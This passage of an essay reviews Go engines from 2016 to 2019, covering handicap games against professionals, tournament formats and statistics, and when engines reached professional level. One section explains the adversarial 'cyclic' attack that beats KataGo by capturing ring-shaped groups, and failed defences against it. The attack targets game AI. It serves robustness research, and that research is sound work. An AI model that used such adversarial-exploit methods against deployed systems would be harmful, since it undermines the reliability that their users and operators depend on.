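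In 2019 Golaxy gave two stones to the semifinalists of a women's world championship in China and won all four games. In *Go Seigen Cup World Women's Championship*, a forum thread by macelee, Uberdude and others, one member believed there was no komi. Rui Naiwei lost a large group in a fight. Choi Jeong was reportedly ill, and her substitute, Cho Seungah, misread a ladder within the first 20 moves. Li He and Wang Chenxing each lost by a single point.

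HanDol had more trouble when it gave its opponent a two-stone handicap. Lee Sedol announced his retirement in November 2019, partly because he felt that AI was unbeatable, and played three farewell games against HanDol in December. He took two stones in the first game and won in 92 moves after HanDol made an early mistake, as CGTN's *Go master Lee Se-dol beats AI player HanDol* (2019) reported. HanDol won the second game, which had no handicap. Lee took two stones again in the third, and HanDol won in 181 moves, according to American Go E-Journal's *Lee Sedol drops to AI player in final career match* (2020).

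In the first game, Lee caught some of HanDol's stones in a net, a loose enclosure from which they could not escape. Uberdude (2019), in *Lee Sedol v HanDol*, noted that Lee could not have captured some nearby stones in a ladder and thought this might have confused the engine. Lack of search was probably not the cause, since HanDol searched 2 million positions before replying to Lee's 78th move, according to another member of the thread. After losing the third game, Lee still doubted HanDol's handicap play. According to Kirby's account of the interview, Lee thought some of his younger colleagues could have won that game.

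HanDol therefore looks weaker in handicap games than in even ones, and training may be the reason. A network trained to predict the winner at one fixed komi gives every move almost the same very low estimate when it starts two stones behind, so the search has little basis for choosing a move. Some programmers addressed this problem. *Spatial Average Pooling for Computer Go* describes a value network with nine outputs, each for a different final score, so that the program can play handicap games correctly. The Golaxy team wrote that it retrained its engine for particular values of komi.

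### Shin Jin-seo and KataGo in 2026

The longest two-stone games between an engine and a top professional took place in July 2026, when KataGo played Shin Jin-seo. David Wu released KataGo as an open-source program in 2019, and it has since become the strongest publicly available Go engine. Shin had lost all five of his games to ELF OpenGo in 2018 and was now the world number one. He had five hours a game plus 30 seconds a move. KataGo had 20 seconds a move and could not search on Shin's time, according to Yangcheng Evening News' *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026).

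Shin lost the first game because of one serious mistake in a corner, after his estimated chance of winning had passed 99%. He won the second by 4.5 points and the third by 11.5. In the second game he played a very long, complicated corner opening that he knew by heart. Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match* reports more than 50 moves without an error, after which a quarter of the board was settled and KataGo had less room to catch up.

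The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports that some analysts had expected Shin to need as many as six stones. It also quotes him as saying that he could not be confident of beating KataGo consistently with two. His caution is justified, since winning two of three games is consistent with a true win rate anywhere from 9% to 99%. Before the match, he had said that beating such an engine in an even game was currently impossible, according to International Business Times' *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1* (2026).

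In 2026 KataGo passed the even-game test, by its best human opponent's own account, but failed the handicap test at two stones with long time limits, at least in this match. Fine Art's record of 30 wins in 34 two-stone games in 2018 does not show that it was the stronger engine, because the handicap test measures the gap between an engine and the humans of its time, and humans have improved since 2018. Shin also had far more time than anyone had in those online games, spent months studying KataGo, and belongs to a generation that trains with engines every day. Park Jung-sang, a 9-dan who commented on the match, thought that without this training even three stones would have been difficult for a human.

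The 99% estimate at the start of the third game is the chance that Black wins when both sides play like a top engine. A human can lose an 18-point lead through a single serious mistake, as Shin did in the first game.

### Dead shapes and ladders

Observers identified specific weaknesses in the engines of 2017 and 2018. DeepZenGo's was life and death, the question of whether a group of stones is safe from capture. A group is safe if it can make two eyes, which are separate enclosed points that the opponent cannot fill at the same time. Some shapes look safe but are dead because one well-placed enemy stone prevents the second eye. Such a shape led to one of DeepZenGo's first four losses on Tygem in October 2017, and Shenoute concluded that the engine still had problems with dead shapes. In March of that year it had lost to Park Junghwan partly because it made the opposite mistake and took living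 stones for dead ones.

In the same thread, moha suggested how this can happen. The network gives the search only a few candidate moves in each position, perhaps two to four. If it ranks the vital move slightly too low, the search never examines that move, and the engine still evaluates the group as alive. Faster hardware helps little, because examining every candidate would enlarge the search tree far more than any realistic increase in speed could offset. moha suspected that AlphaGo avoided visible blunders by searching widely for the first two or three moves and narrowly after that. This was guesswork, but it fits Hideki Kato's finding that more search did not always help DeepZenGo.

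Ladders are hard for a related reason. A ladder has almost no branches, since each side has only one sensible move at every step, but it may run for dozens of moves and depend on a stone at the far side of the board. Beginners learn to read ladders early, but Tian and colleagues found that ELF OpenGo learned them slowly during training and never fully mastered them. In some of its games against the four Korean professionals, its estimated chance of winning fell suddenly, which they attribute to weaknesses such as ladders. The engine recovered and won each of those games.

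ELF OpenGo won its even games against professionals despite a known weakness in reading ladders, which Leela Zero shared. For KataGo, Wu wrote a separate routine that reads ladders and passes the result to the network. He also gave the network a count of each group's liberties, the empty points next to it, and added difficult opening sequences to the training. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) lists these repairs and notes that a programmer can only fix a weakness that someone has noticed.

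### The cyclic attack

Wang and colleagues looked for unnoticed weaknesses in KataGo by training a second program, the adversary, in games against a frozen copy of it. The adversary was trained only on its own moves. During its search, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, but it could not read or change the network's weights. In a game, it could only place stones or pass.

The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. It got KataGo to pass while KataGo was behind on a literal count of the board, which ended the game. The team then barred KataGo from passing until passing could no longer affect the result, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games.

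A new adversary, trained against the repaired engine, found a more serious weakness. It lets KataGo build a large ring-shaped group around some of the adversary's stones, then slowly surrounds the ring from outside and captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game and detects the danger too late, often one move before the capture. Wu hypothesizes that the network passes information about liberties round the ring and cannot tell when that information has returned to its starting point. The network would then count the same liberties several times and judge the group to be very safe.

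The adversary won 973 of 1,000 games against KataGo searching 4,096 positions per move, a setting that Wang and colleagues estimate to be much stronger than the best humans. It still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo searched 10 million positions per move. Searching that many positions can take more than an hour a move on a good home computer, and it is about 125 times as many as ELF OpenGo searched against the four Korean professionals. Training the adversary took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

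The adversary is a poor Go player that human amateurs beat easily, but it beats KataGo, which beats professionals, who beat amateurs. Elo ratings cannot represent this cycle because they treat strength as a single number. Ladders had already cast doubt on that assumption.

Most importantly for the record of 2016 to 2019, a human can carry out the attack. Kellin Pelrine, a strong player on the team, learned it by studying the adversary's games and then won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo account on KGS, without computer help. He won even after giving it a nine-stone head start, with which a professional would almost never lose to anyone. Other players have since repeated the attack against ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero and Fine Art. The automated adversary transferred poorly, winning only 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, so a human who understood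 the idea was the better attacker.

Facebook released ELF OpenGo's weights in 2018 and 2019 and they have not changed since, so a player who knew the trick could presumably have beaten the engine at the time. No one seems to have known the trick, and KataGo's many users, including professionals, did not find it in the three years before the attack. Fine Art is harder to judge because Tencent kept developing it and players tested a later version.

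### Attempts at a defence

In December 2022 Wu began starting about 0.08% of KataGo's training games from hand-picked positions with ring-shaped groups. By May 2023 the original adversary could no longer beat the updated network when the network used search. But Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further, and it then won 47% of 400 games against that network searching 4,096 positions per move, still by capturing rings.

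Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested the question more thoroughly with three defences:

- They trained new adversaries against KataGo networks that had learned from ring positions for a year or more. One adversary won 56% of games against the network of May 2024, even at 65,536 positions per move.
- They ran nine rounds in which an adversary and a defender took turns to improve. The final defender beat all the earlier adversaries, but a newly trained one, which used less than 5% as much computing power, won 81% of games against it at 512 positions per move.
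- They replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbouring areas, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. The new engine reached professional level and still lost to ring attacks.

Another attack gets KataGo to give up two stones needlessly, in a position where the rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the natural recapture. One of the adversary's dead groups then comes back to life. This attack won 91% of games against the December 2023 network when KataGo searched 512 positions per move, but it was much less effective when KataGo searched more. The researchers put the threshold for superhuman play at 64 positions per move.

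Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, because the transformer failed too. In self-play, an engine faces only opponents that play as it does, so it gets no training on positions that neither side would create.

The ring attack doesn't cancel the earlier results. The professionals who lost to Fine Art, Golaxy and ELF OpenGo were doing their best to win, and those games show that the engines were better at ordinary Go. One could object that it is unfair to judge an engine by a trick a computer worked out, since a program trained against one particular professional might find faults in that player too. Tseng and colleagues partly answer this objection by calling an engine human-robust if no opponent can make it commit a game-losing blunder that a human would not commit. Amateurs easily solve the problem of a ring-shaped group near capture, so KataGo fails this standard whatever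 its average strength, as do ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero and Fine Art, which lost to the same attack.

Calling an engine from 2016 to 2019 "superhuman" can therefore only mean that it passed the even-game or handicap test. By that definition, ELF OpenGo was very probably superhuman in the spring of 2018, as were Fine Art by January 2018 in fast games and, if its team's figures are right, Golaxy by late April 2018. There are too few HanDol games to tell.

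## What a tournament place measures

Games against professionals show what level an engine had reached. They rarely show which of two engines was stronger, because few professionals played both under the same conditions. Tournaments compare engines directly, but a tournament place is a noisy measure of an engine's strength on one or two days.

An engine's place depends on many things besides the quality of its network. Search settings, hardware and the time limit determine how much the engine searches before each move. An operator can enter the wrong move, or the program can crash. The rules may differ from the ones the network trained on. The draw decides which opponents an engine meets, and luck still matters a lot when everything else is equal.

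### The arithmetic of formats

An engine has to win three games in a row to win a knockout among eight programs. If it is 100 Elo points stronger than every opponent, it wins each game about 64% of the time and the tournament about 26% of the time (0.64³). Eight equal programs would each have a 12.5% chance, so a 100-point edge only about doubles an engine's chance of winning the tournament.

Longer matches do better. If p is the chance of winning one game and q is 1 − p, the chance of winning a best-of-seven match is

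p⁴ × (1 + 4q + 10q² + 20q³)

The four terms in the bracket cover the cases in which the loser wins zero, one, two or three games. When p is 0.64, the result is 78%.

| Elo edge | One game | Three knockout games in a row | Best of three | Best of five | Best of seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 57% | 19% | 61% | 63% | 65% |
| 100 | 64% | 26% | 70% | 75% | 78% |
| 200 | 76% | 44% | 85% | 91% | 94% |
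| 400 | 91% | 75% | 98% | 99% | over 99% |

An engine needs an edge of about 235 points over every opponent to win a three-round knockout half the time. The favourite's chances are usually a little better in real knockouts, because the first opponent tends to be weak. If the first win is certain, a favourite with a 100-point edge has a 41% chance of winning the title, up from 26%.

Most of the tournaments began with a preliminary Swiss stage, in which every program plays a fixed number of rounds and each round pairs programs with similar scores. *「第８回ＵＥＣ杯コンピュータ囲碁大会」企画書* (2014), the University of Electro-Communications' plan for the 2015 UEC Cup, describes a modified Swiss stage on the first day to select 16 programs, and a knockout on the second.

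Swiss tournaments rank the lower places badly. In July 2017, four programs played a seven-round event on the KGS server, and Zen won all its games. Leela and Aya each beat the other once, but Leela came second with four wins and Aya third with three, because Leela had played Zen twice and GNU Go, a far weaker program, three times, while Aya had played Zen three times and GNU Go twice. In Weddslist's *Hundred and thirty-first KGS Computer Go Tournament* (2017), the organiser wrote that the system was good at finding the best player but "much worse at identifying the second-best". He saw nothing in the results to suggest that either Leela or Aya was better than the other.

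In 2018 the AI Ryusei kept its Swiss stage but replaced the knockout with round robins, so one loss no longer eliminated a program. According to AI Ryusei's *Important changes* (2018), the top six programs from the first day played a round robin for the first six places, and the next six played another for the places below.

### Ordos, August 2017

The 1st World AI Go Open shows how much the format can matter. Twelve programs played five Swiss rounds on 16 August, and the top eight played a knockout the next day. Each pairing was a single game. A regular on the Life in 19x19 forum who posted the results named Fine Art as the probable favourite.

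CGI won all five of its preliminary games, beating DeepZenGo in the second round and Fine Art in the fourth. *Power Report (2)* (Power, 2017) gives CGI's record as 5–1, but the round-by-round results include no loss and no sixth game. Fine Art finished second with four wins after beating DeepZenGo in the last round. DeepZenGo, Tianrang, Rayn and DolBaram each won three games, and DeepZenGo placed third because its opponents had scored more.

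That tie-break, called SOS (the sum of opponents' scores), also decided the last two places in the knockout. Leela, AQ, Golois and Abacus had two wins each, and Leela and AQ went through because their SOS was 12, against 11 for Golois and 9 for Abacus. One of AQ's wins was against a Chinese entrant called Oracle, which the forum member judged weaker than 20-kyu. Golois never played Oracle, and the forum member thought a lot had depended on who happened to play it.

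The eight remaining programs then played in what looks like an ordinary seeded bracket, with the first and fourth seeds in one half and the second and third in the other. CGI beat Leela and Tianrang to reach the final. Fine Art beat AQ and DeepZenGo beat DolBaram, and they then met in the other semi-final.

In that game Fine Art, playing Black, tried to save two nearly captured stones near the centre. DeepZenGo attacked them, the fight spread, and about 100 moves later Black's whole centre was dead. The final was closer. According to Gong and Guo, most people watching thought CGI was ahead until it made a serious mistake at move 203. The forum member also suspected that move and suggested that CGI may have misread a later cut as capturing three stones, when DeepZenGo could recapture at once, so a single misreading may have decided the title.

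| Stage | Winner | Loser |
|---|---|---|
| Preliminary round 2 | CGI | DeepZenGo |
| Preliminary round 4 | CGI | Fine Art |
| Preliminary round 5 | Fine Art | DeepZenGo |
| Semi-final | DeepZenGo | Fine Art |
| Final | DeepZenGo | CGI |

DeepZenGo won the tournament because its two losses came on the first day, although its record was worse than that of the runner-up, CGI. Over the whole event, DeepZenGo won six of eight games and CGI won seven of eight. In games among the top three, DeepZenGo won two and lost two, CGI won two and lost one, and Fine Art won one and lost two.

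### What ranking the Ordos games support

One way to rank the three engines is by the Elo ratings that make the five results most probable. These put CGI about 90 points above DeepZenGo, and DeepZenGo about 90 above Fine Art. The evidence for this order is very weak. The results are only 1.3 times as probable under those ratings as they would be if the engines were equal, and about three times as probable as they would be if the order were reversed.

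Other evidence suggests that Fine Art was the strongest engine. China Daily's *Chinese AI wins computer Go tournament* (2017) reports that it had won all 11 of its games at the UEC Cup five months earlier. CGI's developer, I-Chen Wu, who had hoped for third place, told the Chinese news site Sina after the event that Fine Art was definitely the strongest of the three. The Ordos games are compatible with his view, because an engine 100 Elo points stronger than both rivals would still lose at least two of three games against them about 30% of the time.

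Kong Jie, a Chinese 9-dan, seems to have disagreed with Wu. After the tournament he played DeepZenGo with the help of a program, and he chose CGI over Fine Art to assist him. DeepZenGo won (Okun, 2017, *DeepZenGo wins all-AI go competition*). The game is weak evidence of CGI's strength, because Kong decided which of its suggestions to follow.

The DeepZenGo that won the final may also have differed from the version that lost to CGI the day before. Power reports that Hideki Kato changed some of its settings after the preliminary losses and credits the change for the later wins. That may be right, but four games are too few to show it. If the change made no difference and DeepZenGo's two wins and two losses against these rivals fell in random order, both losses would come first one time in six.

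The Ordos results are good evidence that CGI, DeepZenGo and Fine Art were the three strongest programs there, but poor evidence of their order. The three won all 13 of their listed games against the other programs, so the lower end of the 95% interval for their combined win rate is 75%, which corresponds to an average lead of about 190 Elo points. Distinguishing two engines 100 Elo points apart would take a match of about 50 games.

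### Hardware and time limits

Hardware can easily outweigh differences of this size. Kato estimated that moving DeepZenGo from his server to a gaming PC would have weakened it by about a stone.

According to Uberdude, the UEC Cup used to require entrants to bring their own computers, which could draw no more than 1,000 watts. He estimated that this was enough to run a few dozen processor cores and a few graphics cards, perhaps about as much hardware as Zen had used against Cho Chikun. By 2017 a program could play from a remote computer instead, at the risk of losing if the connection failed. He did not know whether remote machines had a power limit or whether Fine Art played from one.

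AI Ryusei's *Requirements* set no limit on a team's computer, though a team needed prior approval for one that drew more than 1,000 watts. A team could use a remote machine of any size if it gave notice, and any connection delay counted as thinking time. In practice, a team's budget was the main limit on its hardware.

Kato had disclosed DeepZenGo's four Titan X cards at the UEC Cup, but Tencent gave no comparable figure for Fine Art. When a member of Life in 19x19 asked what it ran on, the replies gave only the team's size (13 researchers) and an unconfirmed claim about the budget. Another member asked about the hardware of the three leaders at Ordos and got no immediate answer. Fine Art's win in the March final is good evidence that Tencent's engine was stronger that day, but much weaker evidence that Tencent had the better network or search, since part of the difference may have been computing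 power.

The KGS events routinely disclosed entrants' hardware, and the July 2017 results list every machine. Zen had two ten-core processors and a GTX 1080, Leela an eight-core desktop processor and a GTX 1080 Ti, and Aya an older six-core processor and a GTX 980. Zen had used four bigger graphics cards at the UEC Cup four months earlier, so the two events did not test the same system, even if the software had not changed.

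Teams could also change their hardware during an event. In the preliminaries of the 2018 Tencent competition, Leela Zero beat AQ and finished second of 11 programs with six wins out of seven, while AQ finished fifth with four. Eight programs then played each other twice for four semi-final places. AQ and Leela Zero split their two games, but AQ finished higher and took a semi-final place. In the thread that Bonobo started, a member reported that AQ's author had tripled his computing power for the game against Leela Zero. This account is second-hand, and AQ might have qualified anyway, but a reader could not tell from the results alone whether AQ's hardware had changed.

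Time limits varied less in the main events than in the smaller ones. Ordinary KGS tournaments gave each side 29 minutes plus overtime, while a "slow" one in September 2017 gave three hours and 55 minutes, according to KGS's *September 2017 SLOW bot tournament* (2017). Zen won both this event and the July tournament, so the longer limit did not change who came first. The AI Ryusei allowed 30 minutes a side. Short limits like this should hurt teams with modest hardware most.

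### Operators, crashes and rules

Operators often relayed the programs' moves by hand, at some events reading each move off one screen and entering it on another. A forum thread reports that this happened in at least some games of the 2018 Tencent competition and mentions several misclicks. One possible misclick came in the second stage, when Leela Zero needed a ko threat against ELF OpenGo. Its stone landed one point to the left of the correct place, and it lost the game. The forum member who reported the game thought at the time that software had relayed the moves, which would rule out a misclick, so the cause remains uncertain.

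The AI Ryusei tried to avoid errors in entering moves by connecting programs through a network protocol. Teams whose program could not use it could enter moves by hand, but a wrong entry lost the game at once. The rules also barred operators from giving the program information or altering it during a game. In 2017 operators could still resign on the program's behalf. Such a result depends partly on a person's judgment, since some engines recover from positions that look lost. The 2018 rules ended this practice and prohibited operators from touching any input device during play.

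Under AI Ryusei's *Rules* (2017), a crash led to a new game of 20 minutes a side if the two programs had at least 40 minutes left between them, and otherwise the crashed program lost. The restart rule sometimes gave a program a new game when it had been losing. From 2018 the clock kept running until the program recovered or its time ran out, so a program's place depended on reliability as well as strength.

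In the January 2017 KGS tournament, Zen stopped moving against Leela in the first round with four and a half minutes left and lost on time. In the second round it joined its game but did not play, so the organiser disconnected it to try to get it moving, and it began to play some minutes later. Weddslist's *Hundred and twenty-ninth KGS Computer Go Tournament* (2017) shows that Zen still won the event with six wins out of seven. The Swiss format let it continue after a loss, whereas a knockout would have eliminated it in the first round.

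Rules affected results partly because they differed from those some programs had trained under. This mismatch had already misled DeepZenGo against Mi Yuting. The AI Ryusei used Japanese rules and a komi of 6.5, while many networks had trained under Chinese rules with a komi of 7.5. In a forum thread, *AI RYUSEI Tournament 2017, December 9-10* (2017), one member recalled games that Zen lost after giving away points in the endgame because it calculated that it could still win by half a point.

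The second problem was that two programs could disagree about the result of a finished game. Japanese rules require the players to agree on which stones are dead. At the AI Ryusei, the referee decided when the programs disagreed, and also judged any game that reached 400 moves. At the Tencent competition, a human adjudicator ended a game between Golaxy and ELF because ELF did not recognise that its own group was dead. Few games needed such a ruling, but in a single-game knockout, one ruling could change a program's final place.

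### Missing entrants and the advantages of size

A place also depends on which programs enter. Caixin Global's *Tencent Throws Computing Muscle Into Go* (2017) counted 30 entrants at the UEC Cup in March 2017, including Crazy Stone and Darkforest. Neither was among the 12 at Ordos. Okun said that Facebook was not actively working on Darkforest and that scheduling conflicts had kept away some North American programmers, such as Dave Fotland. The absence of Crazy Stone and Darkforest probably made little difference, since neither had reached the final in March. Power wrote that AlphaGo's retirement allowed DeepZenGo to claim to be the world's top Go program. AlphaGo was the program most likely to have been stronger than DeepZenGo.

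Organisers also decided which programs could enter. KGS warned of "severe restrictions on entry", even for programs. The AI Ryusei of 2017 expected at least one developer to come to Tokyo and operate the program, which was harder for a hobbyist abroad than for a company. It also barred from the final any program whose decision-making code contained copied source code or the results of someone else's machine learning, such as another team's network weights. In 2018 the organisers relaxed this and admitted programs built on open-source code, provided that each added something clearly its own. Places in the two years were therefore won against different kinds of field.

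Not all of these problems favour large companies. Single-game rounds and luck in the draw hurt the strongest entrant most, whoever owns it, and Fine Art's third place at Ordos may be an example. Crashes and misclicks can happen to anyone, though a company can afford more testing and staff.

A company's clearest advantage over an individual is hardware, because it can rent or own far more computing power. Most events did not cap computing power, and spectators usually could not tell how much it contributed to a win. A company can also afford to retrain a network for a different komi. Brian Lee's MuGo, which came 11th at Ordos, was a one-person project about six months old.

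Tencent had a further advantage in its 2018 competition because it organised the event, owned the server and competed. The ELF OpenGo that took part was apparently the version Tencent had already been running online on its server. If so, Tencent was running a rival's engine and probably chose its hardware. There is no evidence that Tencent handicapped the engine, but ELF's finish of fourth or better is a poor guide to what Facebook's own team could have achieved.

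A company can also enter more than one engine, as Tencent did at Fuzhou, where PhoenixGo and Fine Art took the first two places. If eight programs play a single-game knockout and one has a 100-point edge over the rest, its owner wins 26% of the time. If the owner enters a second engine just as strong, that chance rises to about 46%, although neither engine has improved.

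## The order in which the strong programs arrived

A program arrives at a level on the date of the first public evidence that it has reached that level. There are three reasonable criteria for what counts as evidence, and each puts the programs of 2016 to 2019 in a different order.

This section counts time from 15 March 2016, when AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol ended (Fortune, 2016). From then on, every team knew that a program could beat a leading professional. Brackets after a date give the months since the match ended, rounded to the nearest whole number.

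### First win, dominance and first title

The simplest criterion is an engine's first win over a professional in an even game. It can be dated from a single game record, but an engine much weaker than its opponent can meet it. A program rated 300 Elo points below its opponent wins about 15% of the time, so it has about an 80% chance of winning at least one of ten games. A program that plays hundreds of games on a Go server is therefore likely to meet this criterion before it reaches professional level.

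A stricter criterion is sustained dominance of top professionals, defined here as winning about 90% of at least ten games against them, either even or with the engine giving a handicap. An engine only as strong as its opponents would win nine or more of ten games about 1% of the time, so such a record is rarely luck. The criterion's weakness is its sources, because most of the long records come from fast games on servers, and the engine's own team or its fans counted the wins.

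Titles are much better documented. The dates of the ten open events are public, the opponents are named, and other people watched the games. But a title shows only that an engine did better than the other entrants. In March 2016 a program could win the UEC Cup while still needing a three-stone handicap against a professional, but by 2018 it had to beat opponents that were stronger than any human.

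### Why an event gives only a latest date

An engine that wins a title in April may have been strong enough to win it since January, so the tournament date is only the latest possible date at which it reached that level.

The delay can be long because the events were irregularly spaced. The ten events span 45 months and were about five months apart on average, but the gaps ranged from two weeks to a year. If a program had become the strongest in the field on 21 March 2016, the day after the 9th UEC Cup, its strength could not have shown at one of these events until the following March. The gap between December 2018 and August 2019 was eight months.

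Luck adds to the delay. An engine 100 Elo points stronger than all its rivals wins a three-round knockout about 26% of the time, so it would need nearly four events on average to win its first title, or well over a year at one event every five months. Some teams also skipped events their engines could have won.

Evidence that a program was weak on a given date shows that it became strong only later. Fine Art was still at amateur level at the end of June 2016, according to the timeline in Uberdude's thread, so it cannot have reached professional level before July. Zeng and colleagues describe PhoenixGo as an implementation of the AlphaGo Zero paper, which DeepMind published in October 2017. PhoenixGo therefore won its title in April 2018 at most about six months after its developers could have begun.

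A weaker engine can beat a professional once by luck, so an engine's first win may come before it reaches professional level. It will often reach that level sometime between that win and its first title.

Games on servers also make arrival harder to date, because programs often played under assumed names. Fine Art first beat a professional on 23 August 2016, but it was using an alias, and the timeline that identifies the game as Fine Art's dates from March 2017. It first played under its own name on 1 November 2016, and the next day it beat Jiang Weijie, a former world champion. Since arrival depends on public evidence, 2 November is the better date to use for Fine Art's first win.

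### Fine Art and DeepZenGo in 2017

By that reckoning, Fine Art's first win came 18 days before DeepZenGo's, which was the second game against Cho Chikun on 20 November 2016. The two wins are not equivalent, because DeepZenGo had two hours for its game and played at a venue under published terms, while Fine Art played online, almost certainly at a much faster speed, and the timeline doesn't mention komi. If only games at tournament time limits count, DeepZenGo came first by four months, because Fine Art's first such win was against Ichiriki Ryo on 26 March 2017.

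The two engines met a week before that game, at the 10th UEC Cup. The American Go E-Journal counted 29 programs from six countries. Every program played seven rounds on the first day, 18 March, and the best 16 went through to a knockout on the second. Fine Art beat Crazy Stone in the third round by killing a group early, then beat the Japanese programs Maru, AQ and Rayn, and beat DeepZenGo in the seventh round. On the second day it beat Rayn again, then DolBaram of South Korea, and DeepZenGo again in the final. Quartz gives its record as 11 wins in 11 games.

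A forum member who went through the final thought DeepZenGo's move 123 was questionable. He wrote that DeepZenGo tended to play too safely when it was ahead, and that it could have used the move to secure its territory in the upper right. Fine Art was very good at living, or even killing something, inside an opponent's territory. Hideki Kato wrote on the programmers' mailing list, as quoted in the forum thread, that Fine Art had beaten DeepZenGo easily.

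Fine Art's eleven straight wins put the lower end of the 95% interval for its win rate at about 72%, but that rate is against the whole field, including some very weak programs. It beat DeepZenGo twice, which would happen a quarter of the time if the two were equally strong. The result was still somewhat embarrassing for DeepZenGo, which was due to play in the World Go Championship two days later as the only program invited. According to another member of the thread, Chinese media were asking whether DeepZenGo should represent AI.

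Some spectators also compared Fine Art with AlphaGo. One thought it had reached the level of "AlphaGo v18", the version that beat Lee Sedol, and another, Uberdude, thought it was stronger than that. The two programs never played each other in public, so these were guesses based on the style and quality of the games.

Zen reportedly won gold and CGI silver in 19-by-19 Go at the 2017 Computer Olympiad, a series of contests between game-playing programs. CGI Lab, the university group behind CGI, does not include the Olympiad in its history of the program, and medals without the individual games are weak evidence. The result is consistent with the one at Ordos that August, where DeepZenGo beat CGI in the final.

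The second is the AI Ryusei in December. Power counted 17 programs, four of them from overseas. The first day's seven rounds were supposed to reduce the field to 16, so almost any record was enough to advance, and Fine Art's loss to Maru did little harm. In *AI RYUSEI Tournament 2017, December 9-10*, Uberdude explained that Fine Art had kept filling in its own territory at the end of the game, which loses a point per stone under Japanese rules but none under Chinese rules. The mistake is not evidence of whether Fine Art could outplay a professional, and its developers had the night to correct it.

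Fine Art won its other reported games that day, including one against DeepZenGo in 165 moves. At move 74, DeepZenGo estimated its chance of winning at 56%, while another program, Leela, rated the position even. Fine Art then gave up some stones in the upper right corner for outside influence, which it used to kill a large white group.

The official bracket from the Igo & Shogi Channel had DeepZenGo at the top, with a first-round bye, and Fine Art at the bottom. A standard draw places the first and second seeds in those positions, so DeepZenGo had probably finished the preliminaries ahead of Fine Art. On the second day DeepZenGo beat Abacus, from Tsinghua University, and Tianrang, from a Chinese company of the same name. Fine Art beat Mayoigo, Raynz and AQ. In the final Fine Art played White and beat DeepZenGo by resignation after 248 moves. Tianrang beat AQ for third place.

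Fine Art and DeepZenGo played each other six times at the three main events of 2017. Fine Art won both games at the UEC Cup and both at the AI Ryusei, and they won one each at Ordos. Five wins in six games corresponds to a lead of about 280 Elo points, but the confidence interval for Fine Art's true win rate runs from 36% to over 99%, and two equally strong programs would produce a result at least this favourable to Fine Art 11% of the time. Both teams were also changing their programs during the nine months over which the games took place.

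The professional games support the same conclusion. According to Tencent's timeline, Fine Art won about 90% of its games against champions from 14 February 2017. Stronger evidence comes from later that year, when members of the AI Ryusei thread were trying to identify the program behind an anonymous account. One member mentioned that a recent version of Fine Art had won 99 of 100 games on Fox, and Uberdude referred to a win by Ke Jie among them. If the count is right, the interval for the win rate runs from about 95% to nearly 100%, the only one from the period that lies wholly above the 90% threshold. However, the record is second-hand, the games were presumably fast, and the members did not list the other opponents.

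DeepZenGo won 134 of 144 games on Tygem in October 2017, some months after Fine Art's claimed 90% win rate. Many of DeepZenGo's opponents there were not among the world's best, so it is doubtful whether the record amounts to dominance of top professionals.

CGI is harder to place. It had no public even-game win over a professional, so it fails two of the three criteria because it lacks the games to meet them, and it never won any of the ten events. Its lab lists a 2016 loss to the Taiwanese 9-dan Chou Chun-hsun, in which CGI took two stones and White received 6.5 points of komi, so it was presumably below professional level then. In August 2017 it beat both DeepZenGo and Fine Art in the Ordos preliminaries, and DeepZenGo had been beating title holders since March. CGI was therefore probably at professional level by then, though this relies on Elo's assumption that results against one opponent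 carry over to another.

At the 9th UEC Cup, in March 2016, CGI won all seven games on the first day, including one against Zen, but it won two and lost two on the second day and finished sixth. Zen took the title. At Ordos, CGI again finished first in the preliminaries but did not win the event.

### Fuzhou, April 2018

The Fuzhou tournament had eight entrants. Each program had 30 minutes and then ten periods of 20 seconds. Five Swiss rounds on 27 April decided the four semi-finalists, who played the next day. The thread that Vargo started has the result of every game.

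Fine Art won all five of its preliminary games, including one against PhoenixGo, the other Tencent program, which resigned. PhoenixGo won its other four games, two of them narrowly. It beat TSGo, a program based on AQ, by half a point and DolBaram by 2.5 points. Leela Zero and TSGo each won three games. In the semi-finals, PhoenixGo beat Leela Zero and Fine Art beat TSGo.

PhoenixGo beat Fine Art two games to one in the final. The forum thread reports that PhoenixGo won the first two games, and a member explained that the programs still played the third because the final was exactly three games long. Go4Go lists that game as a win for Fine Art, which played Black and won by resignation. A later post gives the score between the two programs as "2 : 2", with links to four game records, but that count includes Fine Art's win the day before, in a game whose record carries the date of the preliminaries.

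PhoenixGo and Fine Art each won seven of their nine games. PhoenixGo took the title because its two losses to Fine Art came on the first day, when a loss did no harm, and after it had already won. DeepZenGo had won at Ordos with a similar sequence of results. The four games between PhoenixGo and Fine Art are compatible with a true win rate for PhoenixGo anywhere from 7% to 93%. Even an engine 100 Elo points stronger than its opponent loses a best-of-three match about 30% of the time.

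Other evidence slightly favours Fine Art. In *Another Go AI Opensourced*, Bonobo (2018) asked whether Fine Art and PhoenixGo were the same program. Uberdude replied that they came from different teams within Tencent, which he believed had worked independently. Before Fuzhou he had thought Fine Art a bit stronger, because it gave professionals larger handicaps. Afterwards he was less sure, because PhoenixGo might have been able to give the same handicaps, though it might instead have been lucky in the games that counted. He also doubted that handicaps to professionals were a good way to compare two programs that were both far stronger than any professional.

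Leela Zero, a volunteer project whose network was trained on players' own computers, finished third after beating TSGo in a play-off. All three of its losses were to Tencent's two programs. Uberdude reported that it had "apparently" used version 11 with a 20-block network. The Fuzhou results are good evidence that by late April 2018 Leela Zero was ahead of DolBaram, which had beaten DeepZenGo not long before, according to the same thread. Leela Zero beat DolBaram by only 2.5 points, but a small margin between programs like these doesn't mean the game was close.

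### PhoenixGo as a second program from Tencent

PhoenixGo won its title in April 2018, but it was already well known on Fox, Tencent's Go server. According to TechNode, it began playing there in January under the name BensonDarr and won 200 games in a row in April. Zeng and colleagues report that it also played as "cronus" on CGOS, a server where programs play one another.

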